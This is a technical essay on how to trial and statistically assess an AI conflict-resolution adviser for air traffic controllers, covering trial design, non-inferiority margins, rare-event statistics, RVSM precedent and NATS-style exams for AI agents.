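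If a provider installs the adviser in one sector and uses the neighbouring sector as the baseline, it may mistake differences between the sectors for effects of the adviser. In Hah and colleagues' data, the distance aircraft flew differed significantly between the two sectors, while the adviser had no detectable effect on it. Comparing matched days in a single sector works better, for example two Tuesdays with similar traffic and wind. Even then, the team can match only what it records, and it may have no record that the neighbouring sector was short of staff on one of the days.

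Historical records cover years of traffic, so they are often the only baseline with more than a handful of losses of separation. They lack most of what a trial needs, such as when a controller first noticed a conflict. Reporting rules and traffic also change over time. The baseline can also mislead if a provider picks a sector because it had a bad year, since the next year will probably be better whatever the provider installs.

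The standard for trainee controllers is a fixed baseline that doesn't depend on who is on shift. It also covers faults that a count of separation losses would miss. The AI agents that Carvell and colleagues tested never lost separation, but assessors graded them unsatisfactory on safety because they hadn't ensured that aircraft would stay separated. But the standard is low for this purpose, because the twenty controllers passed it years ago. An adviser could meet it and still make their performance worse.

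### What to measure

| Measure | What the two-sector trial would record |
|---|---|
| Loss of separation | Each breach of the en route minima, and who or what caused it |
| Short-term conflict alert | Each last-minute warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation, counting quick repeats for a pair as one |
| Detection time | Time from when a conflict becomes predictable until the controller notices it |
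| Lead time | Time from the instruction that resolves a conflict until the aircraft would have lost separation |
| Instructions | Turns and changes of level or speed, per aircraft |
| Workload | Controllers' ratings, missed prompts, and performance on a side task |
| Delay and fuel | Arrival time and fuel burned over the whole flight |

Losses of separation matter most, but they are too rare to be a trial's main measure. Even with overloaded sectors, Hah and colleagues recorded only twelve. Four of those came from the people playing the pilots or from the simulator itself. Controllers caused the other eight: four without the adviser, three when only the associate had it, and one when both controllers did. The drop from four to one could easily be chance. If the adviser made no difference, five losses would still split at least that unevenly three times in eight.

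Lead time gives a trial far more data, because it can be measured for every conflict. To find out which aircraft needed attention, Hah and colleagues ran the traffic with nobody separating it, once with no instructions and once with only routine climbs and descents. In these runs, 26 pairs of aircraft lost separation at least once, and 22 did so both times. For those 22, controllers acted on average 6.4 minutes ahead without the adviser, 9.0 minutes ahead when the associate had it, and 8.5 minutes ahead when both did. Both gains over the baseline were statistically significant, but the difference between 9.0 and 8.5 minutes was not.

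They also measured how many of the 26 expected conflicts set off an alert, using three definitions. The result depends heavily on which one a reader picks:

| Alert if the software predicts that aircraft will pass | Without the adviser | Adviser on both screens |
|---|---|---|
| within 10 nautical miles | 81% | 70% |
| within 5 nautical miles | 72% | 56% |
| within 6 nautical miles, less than 6 minutes ahead | 62% | 23% |

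The first row shows a modest improvement and the last a large one. The large fall in the third kind of alert largely repeats the lead-time result, so a safety case shouldn't count it as a second piece of evidence. A controller who resolves a conflict more than six minutes ahead never sets off this alert, and the adviser raised the average lead time from just above six minutes to well above it. The last-minute tactical alerts, which are closer to actual danger, also fell, but by too little to rule out chance.

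Detection time is harder to observe because noticing happens in the controller's head. An early FAA simulation of an adviser measured how long controllers took to notice a message, understand it and decide what to do. This method works only when there is a message, so it can't compare controllers with and without the adviser. Asking controllers to click on each conflict as they spot it would work in both conditions, but it adds a task and reminds them to look. Eye trackers add no task, but controllers in a study by Hah and colleagues rated the interference from the eye tracker at 6.7 out of 10. For most trials, lead time from the system's logs is a reasonable compromise.

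A longer lead time isn't always better. A controller who acts fifteen minutes ahead may be turning an aircraft away from a conflict that would never have happened, which is why the trial also counts instructions. In the FAA study, the total number of commands did not differ detectably between conditions, so there is no sign that acting earlier led controllers to give more instructions. The count is ambiguous on its own, because fewer instructions can mean better planning or a controller who is too busy to give them.

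Workload ratings tend to be missing when the work is heaviest. Hah and colleagues prompted controllers every two minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 10 on a keypad and gave them 20 seconds to answer. The controllers missed 14.8 percent of the prompts, more of them late in the run when traffic was heavy, so the average leaves out many of the busiest moments. Missed prompts are therefore worth reporting as a separate result. A side task also helps by showing how much spare capacity a controller has. Ahrenhold and colleagues found that controllers with speech software completed more side tasks successfully and rated their workload lower on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

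Recent AI trials add questionnaires on trust and on situational awareness, which is how well controllers understand what is happening in their sector. France's civil aviation university, ENAC (2025), used both alongside the Bedford workload scale in its HYPERSOLVER project. However, people's answers about trust may be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, participants trusted the unreliable adviser less but depended on it just as much.

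### Efficiency gains are not evidence of safety

Delay and fuel are tempting measures because every flight contributes to them. If the adviser saves 30 seconds on each of 300 flights a day, the team will see the total saving of 150 minutes a day within weeks. But if the adviser also raised losses of separation from one a year to two, the team would almost certainly not detect the increase.

The two can also conflict. Some of the FAA adviser's proposals turned an aircraft in front of crossing traffic. Controllers prefer to turn it behind, because a turn in front depends on both aircraft keeping to their predicted speeds. A turn in front could be valid, and sometimes shorter, but it would reduce the safety margin, which fuel figures don't measure.

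Extra capacity raises a similar problem. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech* cites runs for Düsseldorf's approach area in which controllers spent a third as much time clicking when they had speech recognition as when they didn't. That made room for two more landings an hour and saved about 60 litres of fuel per flight. But the extra landings also give the controller more aircraft to keep apart, and someone has to measure how that affects safety. Even a provider that uses the European option of trading some safety for other benefits first has to know how much safety it is giving up.

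The team also has to measure efficiency over the whole flight. A shortcut through the western sector can leave an aircraft badly placed for the eastern one, and so make the journey longer. Hah and colleagues therefore compared predicted arrival times at the destination, and found that the adviser had no effect on those either.

### What distorts a simple before-and-after trial

A before-and-after trial would be the easiest for the provider to run, but it couldn't separate the adviser's effect on alerts from the effects of other changes. If the provider installed the adviser in April and compared April to June with January to March, the later period would have more flights because of the summer schedule, and different weather. Management may also have put extra staff on the two sectors because the trial matters to it. The supplier could then blame the schedule for a rise in alerts, while a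 sceptic could attribute a fall to the extra staff.

Controllers who volunteer may be keener on new tools than their colleagues, and the JARVIS controllers all had more than ten years' experience. Comparing volunteers with themselves is fair, but the result applies only to people like them. For the two-sector trial, the provider could draw the twenty names by lot from everyone licensed on both sectors and record who declines.

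Hah and colleagues excluded Kansas City's own controllers so that no participant would start with an advantage. As a result, nobody knew the airspace, and all twelve said they hadn't had enough training. They rated their workload higher with the adviser than without it in the early runs, and about the same by the later runs. If the study had stopped after a day, the adviser would have looked like a burden. Hah and colleagues assume that it would have reduced workload with more time, which may be right, but three days of data can't show it. The adviser also ignored the convention that eastbound and westbound flights use alternate levels, which probably affected what controllers thought of it. Working around one proposal that broke the convention took a controller about 20 seconds.

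The twenty controllers should therefore train until their performance levels off, and data collection should start only then. A dry run helps find faults of the second kind. ENAC held one for JARVIS in early March 2025, before the first real-time validation session at the end of the month.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover, every controller works both with and without the tool, and different groups do so in a different order. Suppose that in the simulator the controllers resolve conflicts 6.0 minutes ahead on average, that the adviser truly adds 1.0 minute, and that practice adds 0.8 minutes in the second block of sessions whatever the equipment. If all twenty worked without the adviser first, the team would see 6.0 minutes and then 7.8, and would report a gain of 1.8. Splitting them into two groups fixes this:

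| Group | First block | Second block | With minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten controllers | Without: 6.0 min | With: 7.8 min | 1.8 min |
| Ten controllers | With: 7.0 min | Without: 6.8 min | 0.2 min |

The two differences average 1.0 minute, which is the true effect. Practice makes the adviser look better in one group and worse in the other, so its effect cancels out. Half of each group should start in the western sector and half in the eastern, so that the effect of sector order cancels out too.

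The method fails if the first condition changes how people work in the second. Suppose the second group gets used to the adviser, scans the traffic less, and then resolves conflicts 0.6 minutes later once the adviser is removed. The group's second-block figure drops to 6.2 minutes, its difference rises to 0.8, and the average becomes 1.3. The trial has then counted the loss of controllers' skill as a benefit of the adviser. The team can check for this by comparing the two groups in the first block alone, before anyone switches. That comparison is less precise because it is between different people, but a large disagreement with the full result is a warning sign.

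Hah and colleagues reused the same traffic in every condition, with new call signs. This kept the conflicts identical, but at the risk that controllers would come to recognise the traffic. Rotating a set of traffic scripts of similar difficulty between conditions reduces that risk.

### Randomised shifts and a fixed protocol

Once the adviser is in live operation, the team can't script the traffic, so it has to randomize when controllers have the tool. It could pair similar days, such as two successive Tuesdays, and toss a coin to decide which day gets the adviser. Over enough pairs, storms and staff shortages will affect days with and without the adviser about equally, even if nobody records them. Both sectors should switch together. If only the western sector had the adviser, its controllers might resolve conflicts that would otherwise have reached the eastern sector, and the tool would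 improve the eastern sector's results even though that sector was serving as the baseline.

Supervisors must be free to turn the adviser off when they think it unsafe, but the analysts should still count those shifts as adviser shifts. If supervisors turn it off in thunderstorms and the analysts drop those shifts, the adviser's record will cover only shifts with fair weather.

Controllers will always know whether they have the adviser and may try harder when they do, but the people who judge their work don't need to know. Instructors can watch replays with the adviser's display hidden and grade whether each clearance ensured separation. Another reviewer, who also doesn't know whether the controller had the adviser, can decide who or what caused each loss of separation.

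The team should fix all of this in a written protocol before the first run. The protocol should name the software version, the main measure, the rules for excluding data and the largest worsening that would still count as "no worse". With twenty independent measures and the usual 5 percent threshold, a tool with no effect has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Confusion can arise even when a team sets hypotheses in advance. Hah and colleagues hypothesized that the adviser would lower workload, but wrote in their discussion that they had expected it to rise.

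For the two-sector trial, lead time on scripted conflicts would be a sensible main measure in the simulator. The instructors' blind grades would serve as a check on how the controllers gained the time. The provider should give its authority a copy of the protocol before the first session, so that someone outside the team can see any later change of measure.

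## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A trial protocol has to state how long the trial will run, but no single provider can run one long enough to gather sufficient evidence on the most serious events. Suppose the two en route sectors from the earlier example are open sixteen hours a day and hold an average of ten aircraft each. Together they handle about 117,000 flight hours a year. If the adviser is on for half the days, the provider collects about 58,000 flight hours with it each year.

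### The rule of three

If serious events happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). That chance drops below 5 percent once rn exceeds about 3. After n hours without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A common target for serious events is one in ten million flight hours. In its safety manual, the FAA uses that figure as the boundary between "remote" and "extremely remote" events, and roughly equates it to one event every three years across a whole domain, such as all en route airspace. Showing that a rate is below this target takes 30 million flight hours without an event. A year without an event in the two sectors would put the upper bound at about one in 19,000 flight hours, roughly 500 times the target.

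Even a continent's air traffic does not always provide enough evidence. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) covers about 15 million flight hours a year in the region's high-level airspace.

| Target, per flight hour | Event-free hours needed | Two-sector trial | All of that Asia-Pacific traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years | 1 week |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500 years | 2 years |
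| 1 in 200 million | 600 million | 10,000 years | 40 years |

If a single event occurs, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the 30 million hours become 47 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applied a different statistical method to nuclear plant safety and self-driving cars, and also found that each extra failure greatly increased the testing needed.

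The FAA warns its safety panels against treating a record with no reported incidents as proof of safety. A facility may have had incidents that nobody reported, or may never have operated under the conditions that expose the danger.

### Testing for "no worse"

A provider can instead compare the rate of a more frequent event with and without the adviser. A non-inferiority test can show that the rate with the adviser is not much higher than the rate without it, though no trial can show that the two are exactly equal. The team first sets a margin, M, which is the highest value of the rate with the adviser divided by the rate without it that would still count as no worse. It then calculates the observed ratio with a 95 percent confidence interval, and the adviser passes if the whole interval lies below M.

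This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which a small trial will usually find whatever the tool's effect. If controllers have 12 events with the adviser and 10 without it over the same number of hours, the difference is far from significant, but the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 2.8, so the adviser might have halved the rate or nearly tripled it.

The number of events needed follows from the width of that interval. With equal hours in each arm and D events in each, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(2/D). For an 80 percent chance of passing when the adviser truly makes no difference, ln M must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 95 percent interval and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Rearranged, this gives:

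D = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln M)²

Suppose the event is a type of last-minute alert that occurs twice in every 1,000 sector-hours (a sector-hour is one sector open for one hour). Each arm gets 5,840 sector-hours a year from the two sectors.

| Margin M | Events per arm | Sector-hours per arm | Length of the two-sector trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 472 | 236,000 | 40 years |
| 1.5 | 96 | 48,000 | 8 years |
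| 2 | 33 | 16,500 | 3 years |
| 3 | 13 | 6,500 | 1 year |

In a year, the provider could therefore rule out a tripling of these alerts but not a doubling. The number of events needed also depends on the adviser's true effect on alerts. At M = 1.2, the baseline arm needs about 200 events if the adviser cuts alerts by 10 percent, but about 860 if it raises them by 5 percent, which is still well inside the margin.

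### The same twenty controllers, again and again

These figures treat every event as independent, but all the events come from the same twenty controllers. A crossover design removes lasting differences between controllers, but not differences in how much the adviser helps each of them. Those differences could be large, given how unevenly controllers used the adviser in the FAA's simulator study.

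If the adviser's effect on the logarithm of the event rate varies between controllers with a standard deviation of τ, and k controllers take part, the squared standard error becomes 2/D + τ²/k. Longer trials shrink only the first term. With twenty controllers and τ = 0.2, meaning that the ratio for a typical controller is within about 20 percent of the average, the number of events needed per arm at M = 1.2 rises from 472 to about 890. With τ = 0.3, twenty controllers cannot reach an 80 percent chance of passing, however many shifts they work. Forty controllers would need about 1,000 events per arm to reach it. At M = 1.5, τ = 0.3 raises the requirement for twenty controllers only from 96 to about 120.

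Events also cluster in time. Five alerts during one thunderstorm provide less evidence than five alerts on five different days, so analysts should resample whole days when they calculate the interval.

### When a precursor stops predicting accidents

The usual response to the shortage is to count precursors, which tend to come before accidents and happen more often. The FAA tells its panels to base performance targets on less severe effects or indicators instead of the worst credible outcome.

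The definitions of some well-established accident precursors rest on weak evidence. EUROCONTROL defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces those figures to a 1969 study by an FAA group, which relied on the distances pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses the year before.

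A precursor predicts accidents only if the share of precursors that lead to accidents stays the same, and a new tool can change that share. Suppose the adviser cuts last-minute alerts by 30 percent, but controllers get less practice and mishandle the remaining ones twice as often. The risk is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times what it was, even though there are fewer alerts. The team can check whether a larger share of alerts now leads to a loss of separation, the next step towards an accident.

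Counts also don't measure how serious each event was. ICAO's Asia-Pacific report covers large height deviations, in which an aircraft is well away from its correct level. In 2025 the Asia area had 813 of them and the Pacific area 147, yet the estimated risk of a vertical collision was more than three times higher in the Pacific. Duration probably explains much of this. The Pacific's deviations lasted 383 minutes in total, almost the same as Asia's, in about a third of the flying hours. A single equipment problem accounted for 64 of the Pacific's minutes. On the boundary between Manila and Ujung Pandang, the estimated risk doubled between 2024 and 2025 even though reports fell from eight to six.

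Reporting habits also distort counts. South Korea reported one height or horizontal deviation for every 2,092 flying hours and Mongolia one for every 64,238, a thirtyfold difference that is unlikely to be due entirely to safety. A trial should therefore count precursors from automatic recordings, and record the duration and closest distance of each event.

### Simulating rare cases and extrapolating from near ones

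A simulator can produce as many dangerous situations as the team wants. Designers of airborne collision-avoidance equipment have used simulators this way since the 1980s. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they find encounters between aircraft in radar tracks, fit a statistical model to them and generate new encounters from the model. In most of these the aircraft pass far apart, so *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) used importance sampling, which draws close encounters more often than they naturally occur and then weights the results to correct for this. If one natural encounter in 10,000 is dangerous and half the simulated ones are, each dangerous run gets a weight of 1/5,000 in the final estimate.

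Simulating encounters is a strong way to measure the adviser's own errors. It is weaker at showing whether controllers catch them, because people can't work through a million encounters and a software model of a controller adds assumptions. The encounter model is also based on past traffic patterns, which the adviser is meant to change. The FAA recommends modelling for hazards too rare to have a useful history. It prefers models based on observations such as radar tracks, and allows expert judgement where the data are insufficient.

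Extreme-value methods estimate the risk of a collision by extrapolating from the closest passes between aircraft. *Data-driven mid-air collision risk modelling using extreme-value theory* (Figuet, Monstein and colleagues, 2023) combines simulation with one such method, Peaks Over Threshold. The analyst keeps only the passes closer than some threshold, fits a curve to how quickly they become rarer as the distance shrinks, and extends the curve to zero distance. The method needs fewer assumptions about traffic flow than traditional formulas do.

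But the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the standard formula, the chance of going a further distance y past the threshold is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When y is five times σ, the chance is about 1 in 1,000 if ξ is −0.1 and about 1 in 58 if ξ is 0.1. When the curve is fitted to 100 close passes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1.

The method also has a weakness in controlled airspace, because distances just above 5 nautical miles mostly reflect how much room controllers choose to leave, while collisions happen when control fails. An adviser that recommends 6 miles where controllers used to leave 8 would produce many more close passes, and the curve could show a higher risk even if failures were no more common.

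### Pooling across providers

A one-year trial would need about 81 sectors at M = 1.2 and about 17 at M = 1.5. A large provider could run either trial alone, but smaller providers would have to combine their data.

The best precedent for pooling evidence is ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012). It lets one region consider using another's measurements of how accurately an aircraft type holds its height, if that accuracy doesn't depend much on the operator. Each region must still collect its own data on operational errors, such as mistakes by pilots and controllers, because these differ from region to region. Similarly, an AI adviser's raw accuracy may carry over between similar sectors, but accepting a bad proposal is closer to an operational error, so each provider should expect to measure how often its controllers do so.

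Providers should each compare their own days with and without the adviser, then combine the ratios. If South Korea and Mongolia did this, the thirtyfold difference in their reporting would cancel out, as long as neither changed its reporting habits when the adviser was on. Adding the raw counts would let the provider that reports most dominate the result.

A pooled average can still hide a problem. In 2025 the estimated vertical risk was 5.67 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in the Pacific area, above the target of 5, and 1.55 in the Asia area. The average for the two areas, weighted by flight hours, was 2.6, which is below the target. Whoever runs a pooled trial should therefore publish each provider's result and set in advance the worst result acceptable for any one provider.

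### Starting from earlier evidence

Bayesian methods begin with a probability distribution for the event rate, called the prior, and update it with the trial's data. A provider can base the prior on simulator results or another provider's experience. When events are very rare, though, the result can depend almost entirely on the prior.

Suppose two assessors are judging whether the adviser meets the target of one in ten million. Both use an exponential prior, but the first assumes an average rate equal to the target and the second assumes one ten times lower. Before the trial, the first is 63.2 percent confident that the adviser meets the target and the second is more than 99.99 percent confident. After a clean year in the two sectors, the first's confidence rises to 63.4 percent and the second's barely changes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*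 (2019) warns that such dependence on assumptions risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the problem by having the assessor state only what the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the rate is below some figure. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Earlier versions covered only systems that had never failed in testing, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to systems that have failed.

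Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record a failure but not whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An adviser's log should therefore separate missed conflicts from unnecessary proposals. Unnecessary proposals are hard to identify because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can observe whether the conflict would have happened, so analysts have to reconstruct the flight without the turn.

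### How aviation halved the vertical separation

Aviation has had to decide before how much evidence is enough for a change whose worst outcome is too rare to measure by counting. From 1960, aircraft above about 29,000 feet generally had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters become less accurate with height. Halving this to 1,000 feet, called the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), would let aircraft use more of the efficient cruising levels. Earlier attempts to make this change failed mainly because there was no clear method for assessing the risk, according to ICAO's manual.

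Several states began studying the question in 1982 and first worked out an acceptable level of risk, called the target level of safety. Most started from historical accident data, projected improvements to about the year 2000, and assigned part of the total risk to vertical collisions. Their figures ranged from 1 to 10 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. They agreed on 2.5 for collisions caused by errors in holding height.

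Nobody could measure that rate directly, so ICAO's experts broke it into parts that people could estimate. They assumed that an aircraft would pass directly above or below opposite-direction traffic 0.145 times per flight hour. The chance that the two had lost their 1,000 feet of separation could then be at most 17 in a billion. Multiplying these figures gives about 2.5 per billion flight hours. The experts then set limits on how often height errors of different sizes could occur, which monitoring stations could check. The right-hand column below applies the rule of three to each limit.

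| Height error | Largest share allowed | Measurements needed if none shows such an error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
| More than 500 feet | 1 in 286,000 | 860,000 |
| More than 650 feet | 1 in 6 million | 19 million |
| 950 to 1,050 feet | 1 in 59 million | 180 million |

Direct counting can quickly give an answer for the first row, but the last row depends heavily on a model of how large errors relate to small ones. That model is believable because altimeters behave fairly regularly. MIDRMA, the Middle East's regional monitoring agency, estimated the 2025 risk from height-keeping errors at 0.09 per billion flight hours, far below the limit.

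Human error has been harder to control. The North Atlantic, where RVSM began in March 1997, added an overall target of 5 per billion for all causes of lost vertical separation. In the Pacific in 2025, equipment accounted for 0.22 of the estimated risk of 5.67 per billion, and operational errors and in-flight contingencies for the other 5.45. Controllers' mistakes in handing aircraft over to one another caused almost half of the height deviations there. An AI adviser affects this human part of the risk, and nobody has a model of it as good as the one for altimeters.

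Numerical targets also have a limited role in practice. The Pacific's estimate was 15.53 in 2024, three times the target, and flights continued at the reduced separation while authorities worked on the causes. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008), written for Africa's introduction of RVSM, notes that assessing collision risk against the target is not enough to demonstrate safety.

### Who sets the margin, and when

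The safety authority should set the margin, after hearing from the provider, its controllers and the airlines. A supplier gains from a wide margin and a provider gains from a short trial, while passengers bear the added risk. In the United States, this is a reason to give the decision to AOV, the FAA's internal overseer, because the ATO would otherwise be assessing its own work.

The authority can start from the absolute risk. An area with a risk of 1.55 against a target of 5 has some room for error, although one tool shouldn't use all of it. An area at 5.67 has no room, so the authority should require evidence that a new tool improves safety there. To turn this into a margin for alerts, the authority has to assume that an alert is as likely to lead to an accident as before, and it should tighten the margin where that is doubtful.

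The margin M, the highest acceptable ratio of the event rate with the adviser to the rate without it, has to be set before anyone sees the data. Suppose a trial records 100 events with the adviser and 96 without, over equal hours. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.79 to 1.38, which passes at M = 1.5 and fails at M = 1.2. A team still free to choose the margin could pick 1.4 and find a respectable reason for it. When the margin is fixed in advance, a tool that makes the event rate exactly M times higher passes only about 2.5 percent of the time, but that limit no longer holds if the team can choose the margin after seeing the result.

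The ATO's manual leaves some room for this. If monitoring shows more risk than the panel predicted, the manager who accepted the risk may adopt the measured level as the new prediction, with fresh approval signatures, instead of reconvening the panel. Each verified change also becomes part of the system against which the ATO measures later changes. If five successive tools each raised the event rate by 20 percent and still passed, the rate would reach about 2.5 times its original level. Comparing each tool with the original baseline or an absolute target, as well as with the latest system, would prevent that.

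If the authority demanded M = 1.2 from the start of the two-sector trial, no adviser would ever enter service. It could instead widen its approval in stages, an approach that Salako and Muhammad trace to earlier work on self-driving cars. It might let the provider continue in the two sectors once a year's data had ruled out a tripling of alerts, then extend the trial to about 17 sectors to test M = 1.5, and require M = 1.2 before national use. The first stage would allow a large uncertainty, but only for two sectors' traffic and only with a rule agreed beforehand for switching the adviser off.

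## Testing in simulation against the standard for trainee controllers

A supplier can learn a lot about an adviser in a simulator before any controller uses it on live traffic, because simulation puts nobody at risk and can repeat the same traffic as often as needed. Deciding what counts as good control is the hard part. Most researchers have written their own scoring rules, but Carvell and colleagues argue that these simplify the job so much that the agents solve a different problem from the one controllers face. They instead give AI agents the practical exams that NATS gives its trainees, and NATS instructors mark the results. This method, Machine Basic Training (MBT), is the strongest published test of AI agents against a professional standard.

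MBT comes from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Its agents are programs that control a sector alone and send each instruction directly to the simulated aircraft. The adviser in the earlier examples only proposes instructions, so an MBT grade would cover its proposals but not how controllers use them.

### From the trainee course to the machine version

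All new NATS trainees take the five-month Area Basic course. Besides classroom lessons, they work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional en route sector, Medway. They follow the traffic on radar, note their instructions on paper strips and speak by radio to someone playing the pilots. Instructors mark six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors, which include a trainee's resilience after a mistake.

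UK law determines what the course must cover. Instructors assess 39 of the resulting objectives by watching the trainee work, and written and oral exams test the rest, such as aviation law. In 15 workshops over a year, controllers and instructors helped the researchers decide what to ask of an agent. They kept whatever belongs to the core task of separating and directing aircraft, and dropped items that would mainly have made agents harder to build. The final list has 64 observable behaviours, such as solving a conflict in which one aircraft catches up with another. Of these, 22 are out of scope and three only partly in scope.

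Agents can run the practice exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. In an assessment, the agent controls traffic in three thirty-minute exam exercises. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then considers the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

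The exam has no numerical pass mark. The assessor looks for patterns, so one small slip will probably not fail a candidate, but repeated slips of the same kind might. The exam is hard to game because developers have no formula to aim at, but the standard is also hard to write into a rule because passing depends on the assessor's judgement.

### Two agents and two rounds

The first agent, Hawk, follows rules that the researchers drew from interviews with experts, instructors' comments and training materials. These rules keep aircraft apart, shorten their paths and reduce the time they spend below cruising level. The second, Falcon, plans each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels. It adjusts these by trial and selection until it finds efficient paths that meet safety and exit requirements. Neither agent learns from data, so both, like ARGOS, seem to fall outside EASA's proposal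 on AI trustworthiness.

Both agents took the exam in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers had revised it.

| Agent and round | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
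| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a fixed requirement of its search. Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, and one miss was large enough to involve two other sectors. But Hawk's individual runs scored better than Falcon's on controlling, because its techniques came from controllers and looked familiar to the instructors. Falcon tended to choose a highly optimised path over an orderly, repeatable one.

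The developers then changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and give more priority to exit levels. In August every aircraft left the sector at its agreed level, and the assessor saw consistent forward planning.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that Hawk took the same three exercises twice. Between the two attempts, its developers had detailed reports on its faults, so even if they never saw the exercises, they were fixing weaknesses found in them. NATS has 12 versions of the exam, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, so a regulator could require different ones for each round.

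### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

Both agents failed on safety even though neither had a loss of separation. Falcon's assessor noted several situations in which "safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

An aircraft's descent through another's level shows the difference. Suppose one aircraft at 35,000 feet needs to descend, while another is flying towards it at 31,000 feet, 60 nautical miles away. They are closing at 15 miles a minute. An agent predicts that the first aircraft will descend at 2,000 feet a minute and reach 30,000 feet, safely below the other, with more than 22 miles to spare, so it clears the full descent. If the prediction is right, the aircraft stay properly apart throughout.

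But suppose the pilot starts down 30 seconds late and descends at 1,500 feet a minute. When the aircraft are 5 miles apart, the first is only 750 feet below the second, and they lose separation. As with the Boston flight's climb, an instructor would expect the agent to stop the first aircraft 1,000 feet short, at 32,000 feet, until the two had passed. This takes a second instruction and delays the descent a little, but if the radio failed before that instruction, the aircraft would still pass 1,000 feet apart.

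Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, compared predictions with a week of real traffic over southern England. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the industry's standard model got the rate of descent wrong by an average of 1,009 feet a minute, and their own model by 566. The simulator at the NATS college does not include this kind of uncertainty, so a clearance that relies on an accurate prediction is more likely to work in the exam than in real traffic. Simply counting separation losses would reward such a clearance for working in the simulator, whereas an instructor marks the clearance itself.

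Grading the clearances also gives far more evidence from a short test. By the rule of three, ninety minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the rate is probably below two an hour, and two an hour would be terrible for a controller. Hawk's assessor found seven safety faults in one set of three runs.

Software could do part of this marking. Project Bluebird's "technical safety" measure projects each aircraft's path forward, with wide margins for uncertainty, to check whether the aircraft would stay separated if nobody gave another instruction. Developers could use it to screen thousands of runs and send the doubtful ones to instructors, but they would first have to show that it finds the faults that instructors find.

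### How far the instructors agreed

The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers tested whether different instructors would give similar ones. They replayed 19 runs of about thirty minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently.

The average Spearman's rho was 0.59. This statistic compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if their rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two instructors with a rho of 0.59 will agree about which of two runs was better about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

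Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole panel, was 0.64. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the ranks each run received from the instructors. If the instructors all agree, the best run gets only first places and the worst only last places, so the totals differ as much as possible and W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals are closer together and W is about 0.14 for seven instructors.

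The two figures are really one result. When m instructors all score every run, they are linked by

mean rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With eight instructors and a W of 0.64, this gives a rho of 0.59.

Carvell and colleagues also shuffled the scores at random many times and found much less agreement between instructors than in the real scores. That rules out chance as the explanation, although professionals who teach the same syllabus should easily agree more than chance would predict. More usefully, the instructors agreed about agents as consistently as they did about trainees.

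Two instructors can rank the runs in the same order even if one always marks a grade lower, and that difference could decide who passes. The researchers therefore also calculated intraclass correlations, one version of which accounts for such differences in strictness, and got similar results.

A figure of 0.59 is high enough to guide developers, but too low for a regulator to base an approval on one instructor's grade. Read as a measure of reliability, it means that roughly 59 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between runs. The rest comes from the instructor and from chance. Averaging the scores of k instructors raises the reliability to

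0.59k / (1 + 0.59(k − 1))

This gives a reliability of 0.74 for two instructors, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. A common rule of thumb in educational testing is at least 0.9 when a score decides something important about an individual, so a regulator would want about seven instructors to mark each run.

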